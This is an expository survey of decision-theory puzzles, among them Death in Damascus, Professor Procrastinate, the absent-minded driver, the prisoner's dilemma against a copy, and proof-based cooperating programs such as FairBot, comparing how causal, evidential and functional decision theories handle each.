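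Johnny is in equilibrium when pressing is worth 0, the same as not pressing. This requires a credence of 1/11 that he is a psychopath, and so a credence of 10/99, about 10%, that he will press. (Arntzenius gives −80 in place of −89 and slightly different credences at equilibrium, but they do not match his payoffs.)

Armendt answers Egan with a companion case. Mary is considering shooting a rival, and she knows that a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. At first she thinks that she is unlikely to shoot and would hit if she did, so CDT favours shooting. When she finds herself about to shoot, she concludes that she probably has the lesion, and CDT now favours refraining. In Armendt's view, Egan applies the advice for Mary's initial beliefs after those beliefs have changed. Armendt adds that anyone who intuitively thinks Mary should refrain has taken one step of deliberation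 and stopped for no reason. If Mary is about to refrain, she has evidence that her aim is good, which again favours shooting.

This answers the charge that CDT tells people to do what they expect to be worse. But Joyce's account still allows Johnny to break the tie by pressing, which many people find hard to accept. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argues that such cases are not counterexamples, given what followers of CDT already accept about Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius also sees the similarity to Newcomb's problem, and can imagine a follower of CDT insisting that Johnny should press because pressing doesn't make him a psychopath.

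Scoring Johnny's choice from outside depends on what makes someone a psychopath. If psychopathy is a fixed trait that 1% of a population have, making everyone press yields an average of 8.9 each, and CDT's first answer is right. If people are psychopaths because of how they would choose, making everyone press would turn most of them into psychopaths. In that case a follower of FDT refrains, because her decision procedure determines both whether she presses and whether she is a psychopath.

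### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

All of these proposals give the traveller a credence about his own act. Levi and Spohn hold that he shouldn't have one while he is deliberating. If they are right, CDT has more to lose here than in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better whatever the probabilities are. In Damascus, CDT needs the probability that the book names Aleppo, and this brings with it a probability for the traveller's own act. Let A be going to Aleppo and E the book's naming Aleppo. Rabinowicz notes that

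P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

If the book is right 90% of the time in both cities and the traveller gives E a probability of 0.5, then P(A) is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. To avoid having a credence about his act, he must give up his credence about the book too. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts a similar consequence for Newcomb's problem, which he says is not a proper decision problem.

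Both men argue from bets. On a common view, someone's probability for an event is her betting rate, which is the price she considers fair for a bet on it, divided by the prize. Spohn argues that bets on one's own acts don't work this way. Suppose a woman prefers B to A but would switch for any gain above 4. She will pay 10 for a bet that pays 15 if she does A, because she can then do A and gain 5. She won't pay 4 for a bet that pays 6 if she does A, because she would gain only 2. She accepts one bet and refuses the other even though the price is two thirds of the prize in both, so her choices don't reveal a betting rate.

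Rabinowicz replies that the woman should take the first bet only if she is sure that she will then do A. This requires her to be certain that she is rational, and therefore certain of what she will do, but even the weaker thesis about self-prediction rules out that certainty. He repairs the argument by pointing out that offering her a bet changes how likely she is to do A. He thinks this shows that she has no betting rate for A, but not that she has no probability for it.

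Suppose the traveller's credence x that he will go to Aleppo is 0.5, and someone offers him a bet that costs 0.1 and pays 0.2 if he goes there. At that credence the bet is fair. But if he accepts, Aleppo becomes worth 1.1 − x and Damascus x − 0.1, so the new balance is at x = 0.6. The bet has changed the credence it was supposed to measure, much as a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, but he still had a credence before the bet.

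Levi argues instead from betting. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers her a bet on a. She can choose the bet and the act together, collecting the prize by doing a, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. Her betting rate is therefore 1. If this is also her probability for a, she is certain that she will do a, and in Levi's view b is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning removes every option worse than the best, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Leong has a similar worry about trivial decision problems but restores the options by adding counterfactuals, whereas Levi drops the agent's probabilities for her own acts.

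Rabinowicz compares the agent to a driver stuck behind a slow lorry. The driver is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he wouldn't accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. Similarly, an agent's willingness to bet on a and do a doesn't show that she would take the bet considered by itself. Levi replies that such doubt can't arise when she controls both the bet and the act. He thinks she stops deliberating if she considers the bet by itself, and he agrees that an agent who is not deliberating can predict what she will do.

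Levi is right that she controls both, but then the price she will pay shows what she is able to do, not what she believed before the offer. He claims that probabilities for one's own acts are useless for deliberation if they can't guide bets, not that they are incoherent. Rabinowicz thinks they are useful at least for letting an agent spend less time on options she is unlikely to take and for explaining why the traveller wavers. Joyce rejects Levi's way of measuring belief and thinks that agents need beliefs about their own acts to be free, even though these beliefs don't justify what they do. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the betting arguments along with others based on agency, vacuity and decision theory, and suggests many further roles for such probabilities.

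*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes the weaker thesis that a free agent can't always be predicted, even by someone who knows everything about her and even if she doesn't choose at random. For example, if Death had to announce his prediction truthfully in advance, he couldn't correctly predict a traveller who always goes to the city he doesn't name.

### Savage's framework and Jeffrey's

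The formal framework determines whether the traveller can have a credence about his act. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage represented acts as functions from states to outcomes. Going to Aleppo is the function that gives death if the book names Aleppo and survival if it names Damascus. Only states have probabilities, and "I go to Aleppo" is not a state, so the theory does not include x. Savage's agent must also rank every possible function from states to outcomes, including one that gives survival whichever city the book names, although the traveller knows that no act available to him does this.

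Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. "I go to Aleppo" can then have a probability just as "the book names Aleppo" does, and the agent needn't rank anything she considers impossible. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) adopts this framework partly because modelling how beliefs change during deliberation requires probabilistic links between acts and states. CDT can use the same propositions with a different rule for valuing acts, so the framework does not commit an agent to EDT. But if the traveller is certain that he will stay, he considers going to Aleppo impossible, so it has no value for him to compare with staying, and he faces the envelope problem again.

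Levi draws the opposite conclusion, that Savage's theory survives and Jeffrey's does not. This is because he reads Savage's distinction between acts and states as a restriction on which propositions get probabilities in a given problem, so the same proposition can be an act in one problem and a state in another. On this reading, the traveller can assign a probability to next week's journey but not to the one he is deciding on now.

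### Scoring travellers from outside

An outside analyst doesn't need a credence about her own actions. She can compare several travellers, each facing a perfect predictor and a journey that costs 0.1. One of them can pay 0.02 for a fair coin whose result Death can't foresee.

| Traveller | Result | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays | Dies in Damascus | 0 |
| Always goes | Dies in Aleppo | −0.1 |
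| Deliberates to a tie, then picks in a way Death can foresee | Dies in the city he picks | 0 or −0.1 |
| Buys the coin and obeys it | Survives half the time | 0.43 |

Death finds every predictable traveller, so their outcomes differ only by the cost of the journey, and the analyst prefers the traveller who stays. EDT also ranks staying above leaving. At equilibrium, a follower of CDT considers the two cities equally good, because he includes a chance of escaping Death in his calculation, though he never escapes.

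The coin is Ahmed's addition, from his 2014 paper *Dicing with Death*. A follower of CDT won't pay for it. If we ignore the cost of the journey and let d be his credence that the book names Aleppo, then going to Aleppo is worth 1 − d, staying is worth d, and the coin is worth 0.5 minus its price. Either d or 1 − d is at least 0.5, so one of the cities always looks better than the coin. Ahmed considers this decisive against CDT. Its defenders can say that whenever Death caught someone, the other city would certainly have saved him, for free, while the coin would have given him only an even chance. That is true, but a predictable traveller always chooses the city where Death is waiting.

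In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu replies that Ahmed has to explain how Death can predict human choices so well but not how a coin will land. Lu considers several explanations and finds that, once we accept one of them, it is no longer clear that buying the coin is the right choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sides with Ahmed against CDT. It argues that CDT's hypotheses about what depends on an agent's acts leave too much out, and proposes FDT to fix this.

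In the table, the analyst also assumes that Death speaks to all of these travellers. *Death in Damascus* describes an updateless agent who first asks how Death decides whom to warn. Suppose a man would die if he stayed in Damascus but not if he went to Aleppo, and he is disposed to flee there when warned. Death can't truthfully tell him that he will die tomorrow, because the warning would save him.

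## Choices that depend on what the same agent does at another time

The man who meets Death makes only one choice, but many decisions depend on what the same agent will choose later. For example, whether to open a packet of biscuits can depend on whether the agent will go on to finish it. The agent must then predict its own behaviour, and the best prediction may come from knowing its own decision rule.

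### A second choice after the boxes

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong adds a second stage to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. An agent that takes one box then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both chooses between nothing and $10 million. As before, a perfect predictor puts in the million only for one-boxers. If each agent takes the same number of boxes whatever it sees, the totals are:

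| | Takes the larger sum later | Takes the smaller sum later |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,002,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes | $10,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that knows it will maximise at the second stage should compare the totals in the first column, which favour taking two boxes. If it instead expected to take the smaller sum, it should compare the totals in the second column, which favour taking one box.

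Erasing everything the agent knows about itself therefore no longer works. In the one-stage problem, every one-boxer got the same amount, and so did every two-boxer. Here, some two-boxers leave with $1,000 and others with more than $10 million, so two-boxing has no single result to compare with one-boxing. Averaging the results requires a probability that the agent takes the larger sum. If this probability is the same after either first choice, two-boxing is better whenever it is just over 10% or higher, but whether it is that high is among the facts we have erased.

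Keeping the knowledge that the agent is a maximiser causes the opposite problem. Such an agent is certain to take both boxes, so the first choice is trivial. Leong's solution is to "collapse" the decisions into a single choice of policy. A policy specifies how many boxes to take, which sum to take after one-boxing and which to take after two-boxing. Each of the eight policies has a definite result, so we can forget that the agent is a maximiser without losing anything we need. Under the two best policies, the agent takes both boxes and then the $10 million. These policies differ only in which sum the agent would take after one-boxing, which it never does.

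Comparing policies leads to the same choice here as forecasting, because an agent that reaches the second stage will want the $10 million. The two methods can lead to different choices when the agent would abandon the best policy halfway through.

### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example of such an agent is Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 as Holly Goldman. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a well-known variant in 1986.

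A graduate student asks Procrastinate to review a paper before he presents it at a job interview. If she agrees and writes the review, he will get a first-rate job. If she declines, he will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write it, he will get no job. She is able to write the review, but if she agreed to, she would keep putting it off.

Let these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Agreeing and writing is the best plan. But if Procrastinate thinks there is only a 20% chance that she would write the review, agreeing is worth

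0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

and declining is worth 5. She should agree only if the chance is above 50%.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a forecast affects what she ought to do. According to possibilism, an agent ought to perform an act if it is part of the best series of acts she can perform over her life, so Procrastinate ought to agree. According to actualism, she ought to do whatever would turn out best given how she would actually behave afterwards, so she ought to decline. Both sides can accept that she is able to agree and write, but they disagree about whether that ability makes "agree and write" a relevant option.

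People usually state the debate in terms of moral obligation and assume that there is a definite fact about what she would do, rather than a 20% chance. *Probabilism* proposes a solution that also suits people who think free action requires an open future.

### Excusing foreseeable failings

The main complaint against actualism is that it excuses people too easily. Under actualism, Procrastinate has no duty to help the student because she is unreliable, and this would be true even if she were planning to let him down. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he should kill someone today.

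Possibilism has the opposite difficulty. If Procrastinate agrees, as possibilism requires, the student ends up with no job. A friend who knows Procrastinate well should surely tell her to decline. Possibilists can accept this, because they distinguish what the friend should say from what Procrastinate ought to do. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. Possibilists can add that Procrastinate has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write the review.

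This reply is less convincing when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard describes a woman who is afraid of flying. Her best plan is to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket, she would stay at home. Buying it anyway seems implausible as advice. A possibilist can again say that she should, unconditionally, buy the ticket, but that she should not buy it given that she won't board. She still has to decide whether to pay for it, and only the conditional advice helps her with that decision.

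Possibilism can also permit a choice that foreseeably leads the agent to fail later. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who could spend tonight either playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and could give his spare money to charity tomorrow in either case. Both plans are equally good, so possibilism permits the games. But Andy would actually give the money only if he read Singer first, because playing would make him more selfish. On actualism, he should read because of this effect.

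Jackson and Pargetter defended a version of actualism that gives Procrastinate two obligations. She ought to decline when the choice is between agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and write the review when the choice is among longer plans. She can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their argument that she can still do everything she ought to. She ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the review after agreeing. If she did agree and write it, she would have had no obligation to decline.

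On this view, a professor who acted differently would have had a different obligation, much as Jessica Taylor's robot would have found different code if its policy had been different. Defenders of the view must deny the natural principle that if someone ought to agree to write the review and then write it, they ought to agree. Critics also complain that the view doesn't tell Procrastinate which obligation to act on when he expects to let the student down, which is when he needs advice.

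### Which later acts an agent controls

On another group of views, called securitism, a forecast of what an agent will do later counts only when she lacks a certain kind of control over whether it comes true. If a firm decision today would get Procrastinate to write the review, she can't cite her habit of delay as a reason to decline, because she could overcome it now. But if she would fail to write it whatever she decided today, she should decline.

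Schwarz proposes a similar condition for options in decision theory generally in *Objects of Choice*. Something is an option only if a decision available to the agent would make it true. A hiker at a junction can turn left or right. If we also listed "lift off into the sky", it might have the highest expected utility, and the theory would imply that the hiker was at fault for not doing something that no decision of hers could bring about. By this test, "agree and write the review" is not an option for a Procrastinate whose decisions today have no effect on her later behaviour.

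A test of this kind is most clearly needed when the acts happen at the same time. In another case of Goldman's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is going to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic. Given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because this would disrupt traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would accelerate in her lane and hit the back of the truck. Each piece of advice makes sense if her other act is fixed, but she controls both acts.

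### Later acts as evidence

Under EDT, an agent's later acts can matter in another way, because they may be evidence about the present. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, studied agents that act, observe the result and act again. They found two natural ways of extending EDT to these agents. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation using

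P(observation | history, next act)

where the history consists of its past acts and observations. A policy-evidential agent instead uses

P(observation | history, next act and planned later acts)

Evidential decision theory has two versions for sequential choices: an agent can consider what its next act is evidence of, or what its whole plan is evidence of. Causal decision theory (CDT) has only one, because supposing that an outside intervention fixes a later act provides no evidence about anything earlier.

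Their main example adds a visit to the doctor to a problem much like the smoking lesion. Half of all agents have a parasite that makes them ill and fond of cats. Illness lowers utility by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. Seeing the doctor removes the parasite but lowers utility by 4. Among agents that don't see the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten, and infected ones meet one with probability 0.2. Infected agents that meet a kitten pet it 80% of the time, and healthy ones 20%. Petting is such strong evidence of the parasite that both kinds of EDT agent plan not to do it.

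Suppose an action-evidential agent skips the doctor. There is a 0.4 chance that it is infected and meets no kitten, and a 0.6 chance that it meets one. If it then leaves the kitten alone, its chance of being infected falls to 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1/21 × (−10) ≈ −4.3

which is worse than −4, so the agent sees the doctor. A policy-evidential agent treats its plan to leave kittens alone as evidence of good health before it has met one. Everitt and colleagues calculate that skipping the doctor is then worth about −3.5, so this agent stays away.

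An outside analyst would agree with the action-evidential agent, because if agents adopt one plan or the other without changing who is infected, those that skip the doctor and never pet a kitten average −5, while those that see the doctor average −4.

However, the figure of −3.5 depends on a detail of the model. The formula conditions on the acts in a history, not on what the agent would have done. An infected agent that meets no kitten has nothing left to decide, but the model still gives it a second act, which fits its plan with probability one half. If we remove this idle act, every history without a kitten fits the plan. Only infected agents have such histories, so the value of skipping the doctor falls to about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too.

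We could instead condition on a disposition to leave alone any kitten the agent might meet. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have this disposition, an agent that has it is infected with probability 0.2. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2. This is closer to Everitt and colleagues' verbal explanation of the example, and it supports the contrast they draw. But it requires a fact about how an agent would respond to a kitten it never meets, much as Leong's perfect predictor requires a fact about how a two-boxer would respond to a full box.

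### When a plan does not survive its first step

Treating a whole policy as evidence does not commit the agent to following it. Everitt and colleagues show this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a policy-evidential agent values the plan "look, then take one box" at $990,000. But once the agent has seen the million, it values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,001,000, so it would take both.

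Everitt and colleagues therefore consider only time-consistent policies, which the agent would still choose to follow at every later step. Under both versions of EDT, the agent then takes one box without looking. It avoids free information because it can predict how it would use that information. An updateless agent could look, since it would take one box whatever it saw.

One worry about policy-evidential agents is that they might try to make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character whenever it rains. The requirement of time consistency usually rules out such a plan, because the agent would have no reason to carry it out once it was raining.

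Agents that follow CDT can sometimes pay to change what they will do later. In another variant, the agent may sign a contract before the predictor makes its prediction. Signing costs $300,000 and imposes a fine of $2,000 for taking both boxes. After signing, the agent is $1,000 better off taking one box than both, so it takes one. The predictor foresees this, and the agent ends up with $700,000. Procrastinate could use the same method by promising to pay a colleague if she misses the deadline.

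Everitt and colleagues calculate that, under CDT, refusing the contract and taking both boxes is worth $501,000, because they give the opaque box an even chance of containing the million. But an agent that knows it will take both boxes should expect the predictor to know this too. Refusing is then worth only $11,000, the same value EDT gives to taking both boxes, so knowing this about itself makes the contract look much more attractive to the agent. An EDT agent refuses to sign because it expects to take one box anyway, which it values at $990,000.

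The agents in all these examples have only partial self-knowledge. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent gives every act a positive probability, even though its actual policy is deterministic. This assumption avoids dividing by zero, and it means that no agent in the model is certain what it will do.

### The absent-minded driver

So far, each agent has known which stage of the problem it has reached. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle about a driver who doesn't. He is going home on a motorway with two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

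He can't plan to leave at the second junction only, because he has to follow the same rule at both. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability p at each junction. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and drives past both exits with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

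This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted this plan and finds himself at a junction. Over three typical journeys, he would reach the first junction three times and the second twice, so he gives himself a 3/5 chance of being at the first. If he now chooses a new probability q of continuing, to use at both junctions, he values it at

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × [4(1 − q) + q]

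The first part covers the possibility that he is at the first junction, and the second that he is already at the second. The total is highest when q is 1/3, which he calculates is worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect and still wants the same things.

An outside analyst can check this by following drivers on many journeys:

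| Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 |

A driver who always switches to continuing with probability 1/3 gets less than one who keeps to the original plan of 2/3. He may also change his mind again. If he expects to continue with probability 1/3, he gives himself a 3/4 chance of being at the first junction, and the same calculation gives 1/2 as the best probability. Repeated revisions settle at 4/9, which is still worse than 2/3.

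The driver's calculation is inconsistent because it combines two plans. His 2/5 chance of being at the second junction assumes that he continues past the first with probability 2/3, but he is evaluating a plan to continue with probability 1/3 at both junctions. Under that plan he would reach the second junction half as often, so the 2/5 figure would no longer be correct.

Letting this belief change with q doesn't fully solve the problem, as the best q is then about 0.53. This is because he averages over arrivals at junctions, so a journey that reaches both counts twice, while the analyst counts each journey once.

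### Holding the other junction fixed

The game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver had misunderstood what he was choosing. At a junction, he decides only what to do there, and he will make, or has already made, a separate decision at the other junction. He can expect to act the same way at both because they look identical to him, but his present decision doesn't change the other decision. He should therefore hold the other decision fixed when he compares his options.

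Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction. If he is now at the first, leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth

1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2

If he is at the second, leaving is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1. He still gives himself a 3/5 chance of being at the first, so his options are worth:

leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continuing: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

They are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the original plan. He still uses his knowledge of his own policy to estimate where he is and to predict what he does at the other junction. The calculation is consistent because he uses the same policy for both.

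With these payoffs, 2/3 is the only probability that passes this test. Other payoffs can allow more than one. Suppose leaving at the first junction is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. The best plan is to continue at both junctions. But a driver who expects to leave at every junction infers that he is at the first. If he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. His reasoning is consistent and each of his choices is best given the other, yet he gets 1 when he could have had 2. To find the better plan, he has to compare policies for both junctions, as he did before setting out.

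## The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The absent-minded driver can expect to do the same thing at both junctions because he is the same driver at each. An agent whose copy is in another room can expect the copy to choose as it does, although the two have separate interests and neither influences the other. The usual test of what such an agent should do is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect and care only about their own payoffs:

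| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does. Yet two players who both cooperate get 1 each, and two who both defect get nothing.

### How alike the players must be

CDT starts from the agent's probability p that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 2p, so defecting is always better by 1. EDT uses the probability r that the two acts match:

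cooperating: r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 2r − 1

defecting: r × 0 + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 − 2r

The two values are equal when r is 3/4, and EDT recommends cooperating when r is higher. With an exact copy, r is 1, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0.

A follower of CDT who knows her own rule can also work out p. Her copy follows CDT too, so it will defect, and p is zero. She then values cooperating at −1 and defecting at 0, so she defects and gets 0. Unlike the traveller in Damascus, she doesn't waver, because defecting looks better at every value of p.

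Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each player in the prisoner's dilemma faces Newcomb's problem. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000 alone. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. Lewis argues that this difference is inessential. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the agent can't influence it, and nobody has to make one if the money depends on a process that could have been used to predict the choice. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and watch what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

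EDT can favour leaving the small prize even when the other player is a poor replica. It does so when the probability of a match is above (1 + s)/2, where s is the small prize divided by the large one. If that probability differs between the two acts, Lewis uses the average. With Lewis's prizes the threshold is 0.5005, which is also Neal's figure for Newcomb's problem. In the table above, defecting adds 1 and the other player's cooperation adds 2, so s is 1/2 and the threshold is again 3/4.

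Some philosophers deny that the two problems are the same. If a player is certain that the other will match her, she regards only two of the four outcomes as possible, so she is arguably not in a prisoner's dilemma. But Lewis's argument doesn't require certainty. When r is 0.8, all four outcomes are possible and EDT and CDT still disagree.

Lewis would defect however alike the players were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He considered support for one-boxing and support for cooperating with a like-minded partner to be "one opinion in two guises", and he rejected it.

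### Superrationality

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version of the argument that compares two rational players to two good students doing the same sum, who must get the same answer. Since both players will make the same decision, each needs to compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both.

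This argument treats rationality both as the player's method of choosing and as evidence about what the other player will do. That evidence doesn't show which method is right, because if rationality requires defecting, two rational players will still match by both defecting. A causal theorist can accept everything about the students and still deny that a match gives either player a reason to cooperate.

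Hofstadter thought the argument for cooperating works even if a player knows only that the other has similar mental abilities. This claim is much more controversial than the one about an exact copy. The economist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. Otherwise she is like the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play would have won if the others had played correctly. This objection doesn't apply to an exact copy, so only the dispute about evidence and causes remains.

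### Deterministic twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case meant to make cooperation look obvious. Someone copies a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself, moves the copy far away and gives both systems identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the other's, and neither can make the two boards differ. Carlsmith concludes that it is impossible for only one of them to send the million, so each can have $1 million by cooperating or $1,000 by defecting.

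He also objects to the numbers that CDT compares. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 1% probability to its copy cooperating. CDT then assigns an expected value of $10,000 to cooperating and $11,000 to defecting. But an agent that cooperates should not expect $10,000, because its copy will cooperate as well.

*Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a commentary on Carlsmith's essay, points out that the argument requires the two agents to share only the algorithm that makes this decision, not a whole mind. Their choices in the dilemma would then be sure to match, even if they drew different pictures on their whiteboards. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forerunner of FDT, had already used this idea to get mutual cooperation. It represents the agent as a computation whose result may be correlated with the results of other computations.

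The causal theorist replies that the agent cannot affect the copy's choice. Suppose both twins defect. Carlsmith holds that if one had cooperated, the other would have too, while the causal theorist holds that the other would still have defected. If we hold fixed the twins' code and inputs, and know that the code defects on those inputs, both answers are vacuously true, like the spurious statements in the five-and-ten problem.

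We can make the supposition consistent in two ways. If we change the program before it is copied, both twins cooperate and get the million. If we change only one machine, perhaps by imagining a circuit fault, the other still defects, but the two are no longer running the same program without error. The dispute is about which change the agent should imagine when it deliberates. CDT itself favours cooperating if the agent can choose its own program before the copying, since that choice would cause both later acts. Carlsmith thinks the argument for cooperating is just as good after the copying.

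An outside analyst has the same choice. If she replaces both players at once, two cooperators score 1 each in the first table and two defectors score 0 each. If she replaces only one player, the defector scores 1 more. Game theory usually makes the second comparison. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is the best available given what the other players are actually doing, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round dilemma. But this comparison assumes that the analyst can change one player without changing the other, and she can't do that if the players must be copies.

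### Programs that read each other

Knowing that the other player is a copy is different from reading its code. An agent can know that its copy will make the same choice without knowing what that choice will be. An agent that reads the other player's code might be able to work out what that player will do, even if the code is nothing like its own.

Causal theorists also have a reason to accept cooperation when the other program reads a player's program before acting, because the player's choice of program then influences what the other does. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this situation as a game in which each player submits a program. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

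The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two of these cooperate and get 1 each. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get 0 at best. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that this cooperation is fragile. Adding a comment to one of the programs makes both defect, even though they still work the same way.

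A program that simulates its opponent and copies its opponent's move never finishes when it plays another such program, because each simulates the other simulating it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two people write their own versions, FairBot 1 and FairBot 2, in different programming languages. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

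1. If A is provable, FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, FairBot 1 finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. The formal system can prove this from the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, which led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill, "A and B" is provable. Both programs find the proof they need and cooperate.

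The theorem rules out mutual defection. Each program would defect if it found no proof, but the theorem guarantees that the proof exists. A program that can search only for proofs up to some length gets the same result if the limit is high enough.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. A player who replaces one of them with a program that defects gets 0, because no sound system can prove that the new program cooperates, so the remaining FairBot defects. A program that cooperates can get at most 1, which FairBot already gets. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so players in a program equilibrium don't necessarily cooperate.

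FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, getting 1 when it could have had 2. PrudentBot corrects this weakness by cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the unconditional cooperator. To prove that FairBot would defect against a constant defector, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects in that case only because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and ruling out such a proof requires the consistency axiom.

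None of these programs compares the payoffs of its own acts, so none needs a counterfactual about choosing differently. An outsider recommends them for their scores. So they show that conditional cooperation can be stable, but not how an agent that maximises expected utility should reason about its copy.

### Beliefs about a universe that includes the agent

Real agents seldom know for certain that another player is a copy or get to read its code. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that have to learn how similar other players are to them. An agent's history h consists of its past acts and percepts, where a percept is whatever the agent observes, including rewards. A policy π gives the probability of the agent's next act, π(a | h), and an environment ν gives the probability of its next percept, ν(e | h, a).

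Only percepts change a decoupled agent's beliefs about its environment. An embedded Bayesian agent also learns from its own acts, because each universe λ it considers includes a policy for the agent and so gives probabilities for acts as well as percepts. When the agent acts, it updates its weight w for each universe:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here ρ(a | h) is the probability the agent gave to its own act, averaged over all the universes it considers. Universes that made the act likely gain weight, and the others lose it. The agent predicts its next percept using the new weights:

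ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

Suppose an agent gives probability α to the other player being a copy and 1 − α to its being unrelated. It considers cooperators and defectors equally common. There are then four universes:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Agent defects | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If the agent cooperates, it can discard the bottom row. The probability it assigns to the other player cooperating then rises from 1/2 to (1 + α)/2, although no universe contains a causal link between the two acts. With the threshold of 3/4, the agent should cooperate when α is above 1/2.

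An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected reward according to these conditional probabilities. It is the action-evidential version of EDT, in which the agent treats its next act as evidence but not its later plans. Meulemans and colleagues measure how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment by

log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

where w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy and with that environment. In the example, the fraction is 1 + α for the two universes in which the players match. When α is zero, the logarithm is zero for every universe, and the agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one.

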